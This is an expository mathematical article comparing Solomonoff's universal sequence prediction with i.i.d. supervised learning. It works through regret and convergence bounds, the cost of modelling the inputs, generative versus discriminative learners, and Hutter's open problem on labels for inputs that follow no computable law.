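# Solomonoff prediction and i.i.d. supervised learning: what changes when inputs are not assumed independent and identically distributed

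## Two ways to pose a prediction problem

Solomonoff prediction is a mathematical method for forecasting the next symbol of a sequence. It averages the forecasts of every computer program whose output agrees with the sequence so far, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964.

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat". The goal is to find a rule that also answers correctly on new cases. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same probability distribution and no draw affects another.

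Writing the examples as one long string (input, label, input, label and so on) and predicting the next label turns the second problem into the first. Solomonoff's method does not need the i.i.d. assumption, so we can ask what that assumption contributed and how much still holds without it. Answering this first requires exact definitions of both problems.

### Learning a rule from labelled examples

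One example illustrates both problems. Each input is a string of eight bits, and its label is the XOR of its second and fifth bits from the left, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, 01000000 has label 1 and 01001000 has label 0. Of the 256 possible inputs, half have label 1 and half have label 0. The learner sees inputs and labels but does not know the rule.

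Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the usual framework for such problems. It assumes a true but unknown distribution D over pairs of an input and a label. D determines both which inputs tend to turn up and how labels depend on inputs. In the XOR example the input fully determines the label, but the framework also allows noise, so the same input could have label 1 seven times out of ten. The learner receives a finite training sample of pairs, each drawn independently from D, and has to return a rule, called a hypothesis, that assigns a label to every possible input.

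Two numbers measure how good a rule is. Its training error is the fraction of the training sample that it labels wrongly. Its risk is the error to expect on a new draw:

risk of h = the probability, for a pair (x, y) drawn from D, that h(x) ≠ y

The learner can compute the training error, but the goal is low risk, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose all 256 inputs are equally likely. The rule "always answer 0" then has a risk of one half. But a sample of three examples has a one in eight chance of containing only 0-labels, in which case the rule's training error is zero.

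Eight-bit inputs admit 2 to the power 256 different labelling rules, and a finite sample that misses some inputs cannot single out one of them. Statistical learning theory therefore fixes a class of rules in advance. In the example, the class might be the 28 rules of the form "XOR of two different positions". The simplest learning method, empirical risk minimisation, picks a rule with the lowest training error in the class. The goal is to choose a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, even if that lowest risk is high.

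The theory assumes nothing about D's shape, and D need not even be computable. But it makes the strong assumptions that D does not change over time and that the order of the training examples has no significance, which would be false of a time series, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) note in *Statistical Learning Theory*.

### Forecasting a string one symbol at a time

In sequence prediction, the order of the data is essential. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the basic version, in which bits arrive one at a time. Before each bit, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 based on all the bits so far. It then observes the bit and predicts the next one. There is no separate training phase, and the process does not produce a final rule.

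Such a predictor amounts to a probability distribution over whole strings. If μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string x, the forecast for the next bit b is μ(xb)/μ(x), where xb is x with b added at the end. Multiplying the successive forecasts together gives back the probability of the whole string, which makes log loss an especially convenient way to score them. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of one half has a loss of 1 bit whichever symbol occurs, while a forecast of 0.9 for the right symbol has a loss of about 0.15 bits, and one of 0.01 has a loss of more than 6 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss on a string x is −log μ(x).

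Regret compares two predictors on the same string: it is the total loss of one minus the total loss of the other. If the first corresponds to the distribution ξ and the second to μ, then

regret of ξ against μ on x = log ( μ(x) / ξ(x) )

The difference between regret and risk becomes important when inputs are not i.i.d. Risk is the expected loss over a distribution of new cases, so it is undefined until that distribution is specified. Regret is the difference between two predictors' losses on one particular string, so defining it requires no assumption about how the string was generated.

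### Weighing programs by their length

Solomonoff used computer programs as the competing hypotheses. The programs are written in bits and run on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer able to run any program. They must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends without a marker. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives a string of one million ones as an example of a simple string, because a few words describe it, and a random string as an example of a complex one, because the shortest description is to spell it out. K also applies to rules and distributions, once we fix a standard way of encoding them as strings.

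K depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching from one machine to another changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and this constant is the same for all strings. It is small relative to the length of a very long string, but it can matter a lot for short strings because some choices of machine make it arbitrarily large.

The universal prior M assigns a weight to every string, and there are two ways to define it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the first as feeding random noise to a computer. Flip a fair coin for each bit of the machine's input and watch the output, which the machine writes one symbol at a time and never erases. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2 to the minus ℓ, so

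M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

with the proviso that the sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer produce x if they lost their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same program again with every possible piece of padding.

To see how this yields a forecast, suppose an invented machine has only three programs that produce the string so far, 0101. The first is 5 bits long and prints 01 forever. The second is 7 bits long and prints 0101, then ones forever. The third is also 7 bits long and prints 0101, then stops. Their weights are 4/128, 1/128 and 1/128, so M(0101) is 6/128. Only the first program continues with 0, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 4/6. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs for every string, but the arithmetic is similar.

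These programs can run forever, so Rathmanner and Hutter's approximation of M(x) as 2 to the minus K(x) is too loose for long strings. A short program that prints ones endlessly contributes the same weight to a string of ten ones as to a string of ten billion, so M never falls below that weight for any string of ones. A program that prints exactly n ones and stops has to contain the number n, so 2 to the minus K approaches zero as n grows.

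The second definition of M looks more like ordinary Bayesian statistics. Take a large class of candidate distributions ν, give each the weight 2 to the minus K(ν), and add up:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all ν in the class

Hutter reports that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. They agree even though the programs in the first sum contain no randomness and the distributions in the second may, because any chance process of this kind is a mixture of deterministic ones. Many writers read the weights as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, though Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the predictions succeed.

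In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. According to its abstract, the paper offers four models, the first of which may not be equivalent to the others, and few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework around 1970. Solomonoff had considered a mixture over all computable distributions, but no program can list exactly those, because no program can always tell whether another will finish its calculation. Levin widened the class slightly to one that a program can list.

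### The missing probability

Levin's wider class includes objects that are not probability distributions. In the three-program machine above, the next symbol was 0 with probability 4/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that stopped. Such an object is a semimeasure. It assigns weights to strings, and the weights of a string's one-symbol continuations can add up to less than the weight of the string itself. That is, M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1), with equality for a probability distribution.

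With M the inequality is strict for every string. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) explain in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that this is because, after printing any given string, some programs halt and others loop forever without printing more. M in effect assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Sterkenburg finds it hard to take this literally as a forecast, since anyone who thought the sequence might end could have included an "end" signal among the symbols. On this view, semimeasures are mainly a technical necessity.

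Solomonoff's own repair was to rescale. The normalised predictor M_norm gives the next symbol b, after the string x, the probability

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) )

In the invented example the forecasts become 4/5 and 1/5, which add up to 1 and keep the same ratio as before. Lattimore and colleagues prefer this way of rescaling to others for philosophical and technical reasons. They add that most researchers have kept the defective M because it is easier to handle, and that the choice seldom makes a difference. The choice does matter when only some symbols in a string follow a pattern, as labels do among arbitrary inputs.

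### What domination says

Most of the theorems about M rest on a single property. M dominates every computable distribution: for each such μ there is a positive constant c with

M(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every string x

This follows almost immediately from the mixture form. The sum ξ(x) contains the term 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), and no other term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as that term. The constant 2^(−K(μ)) depends on μ but not on x or its length. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) use this property to define M as any semimeasure in Levin's class that dominates all the others in it. They observe that all such semimeasures are equal up to a constant factor.

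Domination implies that the regret of M against μ, log(μ(x)/M(x)), is at most −log c, or roughly K(μ) bits. If a rival predictor has a description of 200 bits, M's total log loss will exceed the rival's by at most about 200 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine, whether the string has a thousand symbols or a million. This bound holds however the string was produced. If we also assume that a computable distribution generated the string, then M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

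Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that the rescaled M_norm still dominates everything M dominates, because it divides by a smaller number at each step and is therefore at least as large as M on every string.

Some data sources satisfy the assumptions of both frameworks, but neither set of assumptions implies the other. Supervised learning allows any distribution, computable or not, but requires independent draws from it. In Solomonoff's convergence result, each symbol can depend on earlier ones in any way, as long as a program could calculate the probabilities.

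A constant factor that is negligible over a million symbols can dominate the forecasts over twenty. Hutter acknowledges that forecasts for short strings can be arbitrary, depending on the machine. He proposes putting existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that the string is no longer short. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of M, there are infinite sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. These sequences have probability zero under any computable distribution, so they don't contradict the convergence result, but they do show that the universal predictor is a family of predictors rather than a single one.

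### Why no program computes either predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the basic obstacle in 1963, while arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam asked for two things that seem reasonable in a universal method: it should eventually learn to predict every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can do both, and Sterkenburg's version of the proof is short. Suppose a computable predictor eventually learns to predict every computable pattern. We can then build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that uses the same procedure to compute each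 next bit has zero loss.

Leike and Hutter apply the recipe to M directly. If M were computable, we could compute a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which M assigns probability at most 1/2. M's weight for the first t symbols would then be at most 2^(-t). But domination keeps M's weight on this computable sequence above a fixed positive number, so M cannot be computable. The same argument shows that M_norm is not computable.

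M(x) can still be approximated from below. An algorithm can run all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and add a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but nobody can know at any given moment how much weight the slower programs have yet to add. Functions that can be approximated this way are called "lower semicomputable", and Levin's class consists of exactly the semimeasures with this property. A forecast is approximated by the ratio of two such totals, which can go up or down as each total rises, so a later approximation may be further from the true value than an earlier one. With M_norm, this can happen even for the weights of whole strings.

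Hutter nevertheless treats K and M as "gold standards" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who wants an actual forecast must decide when to stop approximating. If a computable procedure makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. This objection seems right, and it shows that M is not an algorithm. But it does not affect the theorems, which describe what an ideal predictor would achieve and help identify which assumptions a prediction problem needs.

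### One rule, four orders of arrival

In the example with eight-bit strings, each round adds nine symbols to a single string, eight for the input and one for the label, and the learner has to predict the label before seeing it. The labelling rule never changes, but how the inputs arrive can, and there are four cases to distinguish.

| How the inputs arrive | What determines the next input | i.i.d.? |
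|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Eight new flips of a fair coin | Yes |
| Counting order | The previous input plus one | No |
| Sorted by label | All inputs with label 0, then all with label 1 | No |
| Adversary | An opponent who has watched the learner so far | No |

With coin flips, each of the 256 inputs has the same chance in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, so the inputs are i.i.d. The input determines the label, so the pairs of input and label are i.i.d. too. A coin that landed heads 90 per cent of the time would also give i.i.d. inputs, but from a different distribution D.

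In counting order the inputs run 00000000, 00000001, 00000010 and so on up to 11111111, and then start again. The labels now follow a pattern that has little to do with XOR. They come in runs of eight equal labels, with a run of sixteen wherever the second bit changes. Somebody who ignored the inputs and just repeated the previous label would be wrong only 28 times in each pass of 256. The same method is wrong half the time when the inputs come from coin flips.

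Sorting by label is worse. Suppose the 128 inputs with label 0 come first, in counting order, followed by the 128 with label 1. A learner that stops after 100 examples has seen only label 0. "Always answer 0" then has a training error of zero, but its risk on a new input drawn by coin flips is one half. The order guarantees this outcome, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

The adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's past forecasts, and its choices may not follow any computable rule. But it cannot change the labels, which the XOR rule still determines. It is therefore weaker than the adversary in Putnam's argument, which chooses the symbols to be forecast so that the predictor fails.

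Only the first of the four processes, fair coin flips, satisfies the i.i.d. assumption. The assumption applies to the process that generates the inputs and not to the resulting list, because coin flips could also produce the inputs in perfect counting order, with probability 2^-2048 for one full pass. Three of the four processes follow a computable law, since a short program can calculate the probabilities for coin flips, counting and sorting. Only the adversary can choose inputs in a way that no such program describes.

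## Predicting inputs and labels as one string

Once the labelled examples form a single joint string, the general theorems about M apply to it directly. But they concern prediction of the whole string, most of which consists of inputs that a supervised learner does not need to predict.

### Writing a data set as a string

In the XOR example every input has eight bits, so every ninth symbol is a label. Films and sentences differ in length, so if we wrote them one after another, we couldn't tell where an input ends and its label begins. Bauwens and Kuznetsov therefore use a prefix-free encoding, in which no input's code is the beginning of another's. One simple code puts a 1 before each bit of the input and a 0 after the last bit, so that 011 becomes 1011110. This roughly doubles the length, but codes that start with the length of the input can be shorter. A binary label needs no code, because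 it is always one symbol.

If ⟨x⟩ is the code for the input x, the joint string for n examples is

⟨x₁⟩ y₁ ⟨x₂⟩ y₂ … ⟨xₙ⟩ yₙ

To predict the label of a new input x, we add its code to the string h of past examples and compare the two possible continuations:

probability of label b = M(h⟨x⟩b) / ( M(h⟨x⟩0) + M(h⟨x⟩1) )

This is the forecast of M_norm at that position. Suppose the past examples are 01000000 with label 1 and 01001000 with label 0, and the new input is 00001000. The forecast depends on the weights of two 27-symbol strings that differ only in the last symbol. Only programs that print the entire string, including all 24 input bits, contribute to these weights, so a program that computes the XOR of two positions but doesn't print the inputs contributes nothing.

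Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, treats classification the same way, as continuing a sequence of pairs that ends in an unlabelled input. We could write labels with more than two values as blocks of bits, such as five bits for each of 26 letters. But Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, points out that predicting a block differs from predicting its bits in turn, because the predictor has to choose the whole block before seeing any of it. He says the theorems also hold for larger alphabets, though the proofs are rather complex. Binary labels are enough to show what happens to the inputs.

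### The regret bound on a joint string

On any joint string, however it was generated, M_norm's total log loss exceeds that of a computable predictor μ by at most log(1/w), or about K(μ) bits, where w is the constant with which M_norm dominates μ. Sterkenburg proves the same kind of regret bound for any weighted mixture of predictors.

But the bound covers inputs and labels together. If we separate the two and rearrange, we get

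M_norm's loss on labels ≤ rival's loss on labels + log(1/w) + (rival's loss on inputs − M_norm's loss on inputs)

The bracket can be very large. Suppose the inputs arrive in counting order, and the rival treats input bits as fair coin flips and computes each label by XOR. It loses nothing on the labels but 8 bits per round on the inputs, or 8,000 bits over 1,000 rounds. If a 60-bit program prints the whole sequence by counting and applying XOR, M_norm's total loss is at most about 60 bits, so the bracket is at least about 7,940 bits. Giving every label a probability of one half would lose only 1,000 bits. The bound therefore gives no useful limit on label loss with this rival, even though the rival predicts every label perfectly.

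If we instead choose the 60-bit program as the rival, M_norm's total loss over all symbols is at most about 60 bits, however long the string gets. Suppose we always guess the symbol that M_norm considers more probable. When a guess is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most one half, so M_norm's loss on it was at least 1 bit. We therefore guess at most about 60 labels wrong. The regret bound gives a useful bound on the labels only if the rival predicts the inputs nearly as well as M_norm does.

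### The convergence theorem

If we assume that the joint string comes from a computable distribution μ, the inputs can no longer cause this particular problem. Let k be the complexity K(μ). The theorem, which Solomonoff proved, concerns the difference between the true probability of the next symbol and the probability that M_norm gives it. If we square this difference at every position and add up the squares, the expected total is at most

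(k ln 2)/2 + a constant

no matter how long the string is. The constant depends only on the universal machine. The proof has three steps, and it is convenient to use natural logarithms.

M_norm dominates μ, meaning that for every string z, M_norm(z) is at least μ(z) × 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. So ln(μ(z)/M_norm(z)) is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The relative entropy, Dₙ, is the average of this logarithm over strings of length n, weighted by their true probabilities, so it has the same bound.

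**The chain rule.** The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its symbols, so the logarithm of μ(z)/M_norm(z) is a sum with one term per position. Let p be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, given the past, and let q be M_norm's forecast. The expected term at that position is

d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and Dₙ is the expected sum of the d's. Each d is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise.

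Pinsker's inequality states that 2(p − q)² ≤ d for any p and q. For example, when p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the left side is 0.0200 and d is about 0.0204. Summing over all positions shows that twice the expected sum of squared errors is at most Dₙ, which is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Dividing by two gives the theorem.

The limit Hutter proves in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* is twice this one, because he adds the squared errors for both possible symbols at each position. He also shows that if the expected sum of squared errors is at most c, then the expected number of positions where the forecast is off by more than ε is at most c/ε².

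On average, no predictor has lower loss than the true distribution, so no term in the sum is negative. We can therefore drop the terms for input bits, and the bound still holds for the labels. This step would fail on an individual string, because M_norm can have lower loss on the inputs than the predictor it is compared with, and its excess loss on the labels could then exceed the bound.

### The cost of describing the inputs

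The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for labels, but k is the complexity of the distribution over the whole joint string. A program for that distribution must generate inputs with the right probabilities and then label them. If the rule takes 200 bits to describe and the input generator takes 1,000,000, k can be about 1,000,200. The table compares this with a hypothetical case in which the inputs take no bits to describe. It omits the machine-dependent constant and assumes noiseless labels in the second row.

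| | Rule alone (200 bits) | Rule and input generator (1,000,200 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the expected sum of squared errors | about 69 | about 347,000 |
| Labels needed before the limit beats always forecasting one half | about 280 | about 1.4 million |
| Limit on the expected number of labels off by more than 0.1 | about 6,900 | about 35 million |

The second row follows because a constant forecast of one half has a squared error of 1/4 on every noiseless label. With fewer than 1.4 million labels, a predictor that learned nothing could stay within the larger limit.

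Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example is a classifier that distinguishes black-and-white films from colour films in mp4 files. The rule should be relatively easy to learn, since it only has to decode some frames and check whether they contain colour. But a realistic probability distribution over films would have to account for how likely every scene, face and camera movement is, and they add that it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean here. Nearly all of k would describe films in general rather than the difference between black-and-white and colour.

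Labels with noise have the same problem. Hutter's 2001 paper bounds the total loss of decisions as well as the accuracy of probabilities, and its proof lets the loss differ from step to step. We can therefore count 1 for a wrong label and 0 for anything at an input position. If L is the expected number of mistakes made with full knowledge of μ, the expected number of additional mistakes is at most

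D + √(4LD + D²), where D is at most k ln 2 plus a constant

Suppose there are a million labels and noise flips one in ten, so L is 100,000. With k = 200, the formula allows about 7,600 additional mistakes, under one per cent of the labels. With k = 1,000,200, it allows more than 1.5 million, which exceeds the number of labels.

A cruder model of the inputs can be shorter, but it predicts them less well. Hutter considers the case where the true distribution isn't in the mixture but a similar one is. The relative entropy is then at most ln(1/w), where w is the similar distribution's weight, plus the total divergence between the two distributions, provided this total stays finite. A crude model of films would lose additional bits on every new film. For a fixed number of films, we can choose the model that minimises its length plus its accumulated excess loss, but this minimum is likely to be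 large too.

The input cost also appears in a version of the theory that limits computing time. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, construct an efficient predictor on the assumption that NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check, are also quick to solve on average. When they apply it to independently drawn inputs, the number of examples it needs for an error of ε is on the order of

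(s + a)/ε²

where s is the length of the labelling rule in bits and a is the number of bits needed to specify the input generator. They cite a matching lower bound for noisy labels when a is a constant, so the cost of the rule is unavoidable in general. That lower bound doesn't show that a large a is unavoidable as well.

All the limits in this section are upper limits, so M_norm's error on labels could be much smaller than 347,000. The proof bounds the total error over all positions, and since a film file contains billions of bits for each label, most of the error could well occur at input positions. But the proof doesn't show how the total is divided between inputs and labels, so in the worst case all of it could fall on the labels. To find out what is likely to happen, we have to look at how the weights change.

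### How input bits change the weights

A mixture's forecast is a weighted average of its components' forecasts, and the weights change with every symbol. Hutter writes the update as

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × (ν's probability for the symbol) / (the mixture's probability for the symbol)

Input symbols and label symbols update the weights by the same rule. If one component's log loss in a round is 3 bits lower than another's, its weight relative to the other rises by a factor of 8, whether the difference comes from the input or the label. Since inputs usually have many more bits than labels, they can have a much larger effect on the weights.

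A variation on the XOR example shows what this can do. Let the second and fifth bits of each input be fair coin flips, and let each of the other six bits be 1 with probability 0.9. The label is still the XOR of the second and fifth bits, so the biased bits are irrelevant to it. Assume that describing the bias adds 30 bits to a program and describing the XOR rule adds 20. That gives four candidate programs, with these average losses per round:

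| Program | Additional length | Loss on input | Loss on label | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair inputs, random labels | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Biased inputs, random labels | 30 | 4.8 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Fair inputs, XOR labels | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Biased inputs, XOR labels | 50 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

Suppose the mixture contains only two programs, "biased inputs, random labels" and "fair inputs, XOR labels". The XOR program is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with about a thousand times as much weight, and the label forecasts are nearly perfect at first. But the random-label program predicts the inputs better, and after subtracting the 1 bit it loses on each label, it has a net gain of about 2.2 bits per round. The two weights are roughly equal after five rounds, and after twenty the random-label program's weight is typically more than ten billion times larger. The label forecasts are then close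 to one half and stay there. In this mixture, more data makes the label forecasts worse, even though one of the two programs contains the correct rule.

Adding "biased inputs, XOR labels" fixes this. It starts 20 bits behind "biased inputs, random labels", gains 1 bit per round, and catches up after 20 rounds. By round 30 it has about a thousand times as much weight. The same happens whenever a best input model exists. The program that combines this model with the best rule may be longer by a fixed number of bits, but any competitor whose forecasts stay worse keeps losing bits, so the combination eventually outweighs it.

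With all four programs in the mixture, the label forecasts in every round are the same as if the inputs were given rather than predicted. Each program's additional length is the length of its input model plus the length of its rule, so its starting weight is the product of a weight for the input model and a weight for the rule. The probability it assigns to the data is also a product, with one factor from the input model and one from the rule. When we compute the forecast for a label, the sum over input models appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The delay of 20 rounds therefore comes entirely from the 20 bits of the rule.

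If M had this product form, the 1,000,000-bit input generator would be harmless, and the limit of 347,000 would be far too high. M does contain every combination of a computable input model and a computable rule, but its weights aren't exact products, because a program can use the same code to generate inputs and to label them. For example, a film generator might include a setting for colour, and a program that contains it could label films with almost no extra code. Other shared code could let a program add a wrong rule in only a few bits. The cancellation is therefore a reason to expect better results than the convergence theorem guarantees, but it doesn't prove them. A bound that depends on the rule alone needs a different argument, and so does the case in which the inputs follow no computable law and there is no best input model to combine with the rule.

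### When inputs carry information about the rule

Shared code can also be an advantage. Suppose each input is a noisy copy of one of two hidden, random 1,000-bit patterns. The noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.1, and the label records which pattern the input came from. Two copies of the same pattern differ in about 180 places and copies of different patterns in about 500, so the inputs form two clear clusters even without labels.

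A program that treats the input bits as coin flips loses 1,000 bits per input. A program that contains both patterns loses about 470, which is 1 bit for the choice of pattern plus 0.47 bits for each of the 1,000 positions. This saves 530 bits per input. Storing the patterns takes 2,000 bits. If the rest of the program takes another 500, the total saving exceeds the program's length by the fifth input.

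Once a program contains both patterns, it needs roughly one more bit to label the inputs, to specify which pattern has label 1. A standalone labelling rule must also specify how to tell the clusters apart. Storing the first 50 positions of a pattern takes about 50 bits and is nearly as reliable as storing the whole pattern. Those 50 bits are few compared with the 2,500 bits of the full program, but they are most of the standalone rule's length, so the joint predictor, which doesn't need them, can need far fewer labels.

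The gain is larger if many inputs have no labels. If we write a thousand unlabelled inputs at the start of the string, the programs that contain the two patterns will have nearly all the weight before the first label. That label then removes most of the remaining uncertainty about how to label the inputs. A method that only compares fixed labelling rules on labelled pairs can't use the unlabelled inputs.

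This depends on the clusters being related to the labels. Films might cluster by resolution or by the software that compressed them, neither of which determines whether they are in colour. A program that labels by cluster would then often be wrong. If its labels were no better than chance, it would lose at least about 1 bit per label, and a correct 200-bit rule combined with the same input model would catch up after about 200 labels. A broad mixture can therefore recover from misleading clusters, unlike a method that considers only cluster-based labels.

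### Generative and discriminative learning

Machine learning has a similar choice between generative and discriminative methods. A generative method estimates how common each class is and what its inputs look like, then uses Bayes' rule to find the more probable class for a new input. A discriminative method looks directly for a rule that labels the training examples well. Predicting a joint string with M is closer to the generative approach because it models the inputs as well as the labels.

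Modelling the inputs can greatly reduce the data needed if the model is simple. Naive Bayes is a generative method that treats the features of an input as independent of each other within each class, so it can estimate them one at a time. Logistic regression is its discriminative counterpart and fits one weight per feature directly to the labels. In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed that naive Bayes can approach its best accuracy with far fewer examples than logistic regression needs to approach its own. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends this result to more than two classes. Under mild assumptions, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes, and to the number of features for logistic regression. Going from a thousand features to a million would double the number of examples naive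 Bayes needs, while logistic regression would need a thousand times as many.

This advantage concerns how quickly each method approaches its own limit, and the limits can differ. Ng and Jordan also showed, under minimal assumptions, that with unlimited data the generative method is no more accurate than the corresponding discriminative one. If features aren't independent within a class, naive Bayes can converge to a worse rule. Naive Bayes approaches its limit quickly because its model of the inputs is crude, so the results don't show that an accurate model of complicated inputs can be learned from little data.

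There are also problems that generative methods cannot solve at all, at least if they process the classes separately. Long, Servedio and Simon (2007), in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails*, construct one from two hidden strings r and s, each n bits long. Every example is one of three kinds:

- With probability 1/3, the input is r with a marker, and its label is positive.
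- With probability 1/3, the input is s with a different marker, and its label is negative.
- With probability 1/3, the input names a random position i, and its label is positive if r and s have the same bit at that position and negative otherwise.

Once a discriminative learner has seen both r and s, it can label every input correctly. Fourteen examples are enough to see both with probability above 99 per cent, however large n is.

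The generative learner in their framework uses only the positive examples to compute one score for each input, and only the negative examples to compute another. It then chooses the class with the higher score. For a position i that isn't in the training data, the positive score can depend on r's bit but not on s's, and the negative score can depend on s's bit but not on r's. Let P₀ and P₁ be the positive scores when r's bit is 0 and 1, and N₀ and N₁ the negative scores when s's bit is 0 and 1. Correct labels would require

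P₀ > N₀ and P₁ > N₁, but also P₀ < N₁ and P₁ < N₀

The first pair of inequalities implies that P₀ + P₁ is greater than N₀ + N₁, and the second pair implies that it is smaller. At least one of the four combinations of bits therefore gets the wrong label. Since n can be as large as we like, no fixed number of examples is enough.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is arguably artificial. Their paper replaces a 2006 version by Long and Servedio, which claimed a separation in computing time but had a flawed proof. The corrected result is only about how many examples are needed.

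The result doesn't apply to M, because the joint string contains examples from both classes and a single program can use all of them. M's guarantee for this problem is quite good. A short program can describe the whole procedure, including the random choice of r and s, and needs only roughly log n bits to specify n. So k is small, even though r and s together contain 2n random bits. The generative learner is limited here by its lack of access to both classes at once, and modelling the inputs does no harm.

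Inputs that are hard to model are a problem for M. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of character recognition. People and computers can both recognise characters, so it is reasonable to assume that a fairly simple pattern connects an image to the character it shows. It is much less reasonable to assume that the images come from a simple distribution, or even a computable one. Lattimore and colleagues think discriminative learning arose because of this mismatch.

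## Predicting labels when the inputs follow no computable law

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, says that any child would soon notice the repetition and predict the even-numbered bits perfectly, even if no program could generate the odd-numbered ones. He did not know whether Solomonoff prediction would do the same.

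This is a minimal supervised learning problem. Each odd bit is an input, the next bit is its label, and the labelling rule is "copy the input". Hutter treated it as the simplest case of the broader question of how a universal predictor handles complex but irrelevant material. He notes that such material does no harm if it comes from a computable distribution. Otherwise the answer was unknown, and according to Lattimore and colleagues, experts could not answer the copying question for six years.

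### Why the usual proof fails

The convergence theorem for joint strings requires a computable distribution over inputs and labels together. We could try to supply one by treating the odd bits as fair coin flips. "Flip a coin, then copy the result" is a computable distribution with a very short description, so the theorem applies. The forecasts for the even bits then converge to the truth with probability 1.

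But that probability applies only when the odd bits come from a fair coin. If ones outnumber zeros two to one among the odd bits in the long run, the sequence belongs to a set of probability zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. M can fail on a sequence in such a set. In *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) construct a version of M and a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness, but on which M's forecasts do not converge to the true probabilities. Hutter asks about every possible sequence of odd bits, so a result that holds with probability 1 cannot answer his question.

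The regret bound does hold on every individual string, but it limits only the total loss over inputs and labels. A mixture of two components shows how bad the label forecasts can then get:

- Component A treats the odd bits as coin flips and is certain that every even bit is 0.
- Component B is certain that every odd bit is 0 and treats the even bits as coin flips.

If A and B each start with weight 1/2 and the sequence is all zeros, then after the first bit A has a loss of 1 bit and B has none, so their weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The forecast that the second bit is 0 is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. B then loses 1 bit on the second symbol, the weights return to 1/2 each, and the cycle repeats. The forecast that an even-numbered bit is 0 is therefore always 2/3, although A predicts all of these bits perfectly and began with half the weight.

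The regret bound does not reveal this. The mixture and A each lose exactly 1 bit per pair, so the mixture's regret against A is zero after every pair. But the mixture loses about 0.42 bits on each input and about 0.58 bits on each label, while A loses the full bit on the input and nothing on the label.

M includes a program that prints only zeros, which would fix this example. In general, the fix is to combine the correct rule with the best computable model of the inputs, as in the XOR example with biased bits. When the inputs follow no computable law, there may be no best model, because for any computable model, another might predict the inputs better by an amount that keeps growing. In that case, no single combination permanently holds most of the mixture's weight, and programs with better input models but wrong labels could conceivably keep gaining weight, one after another.

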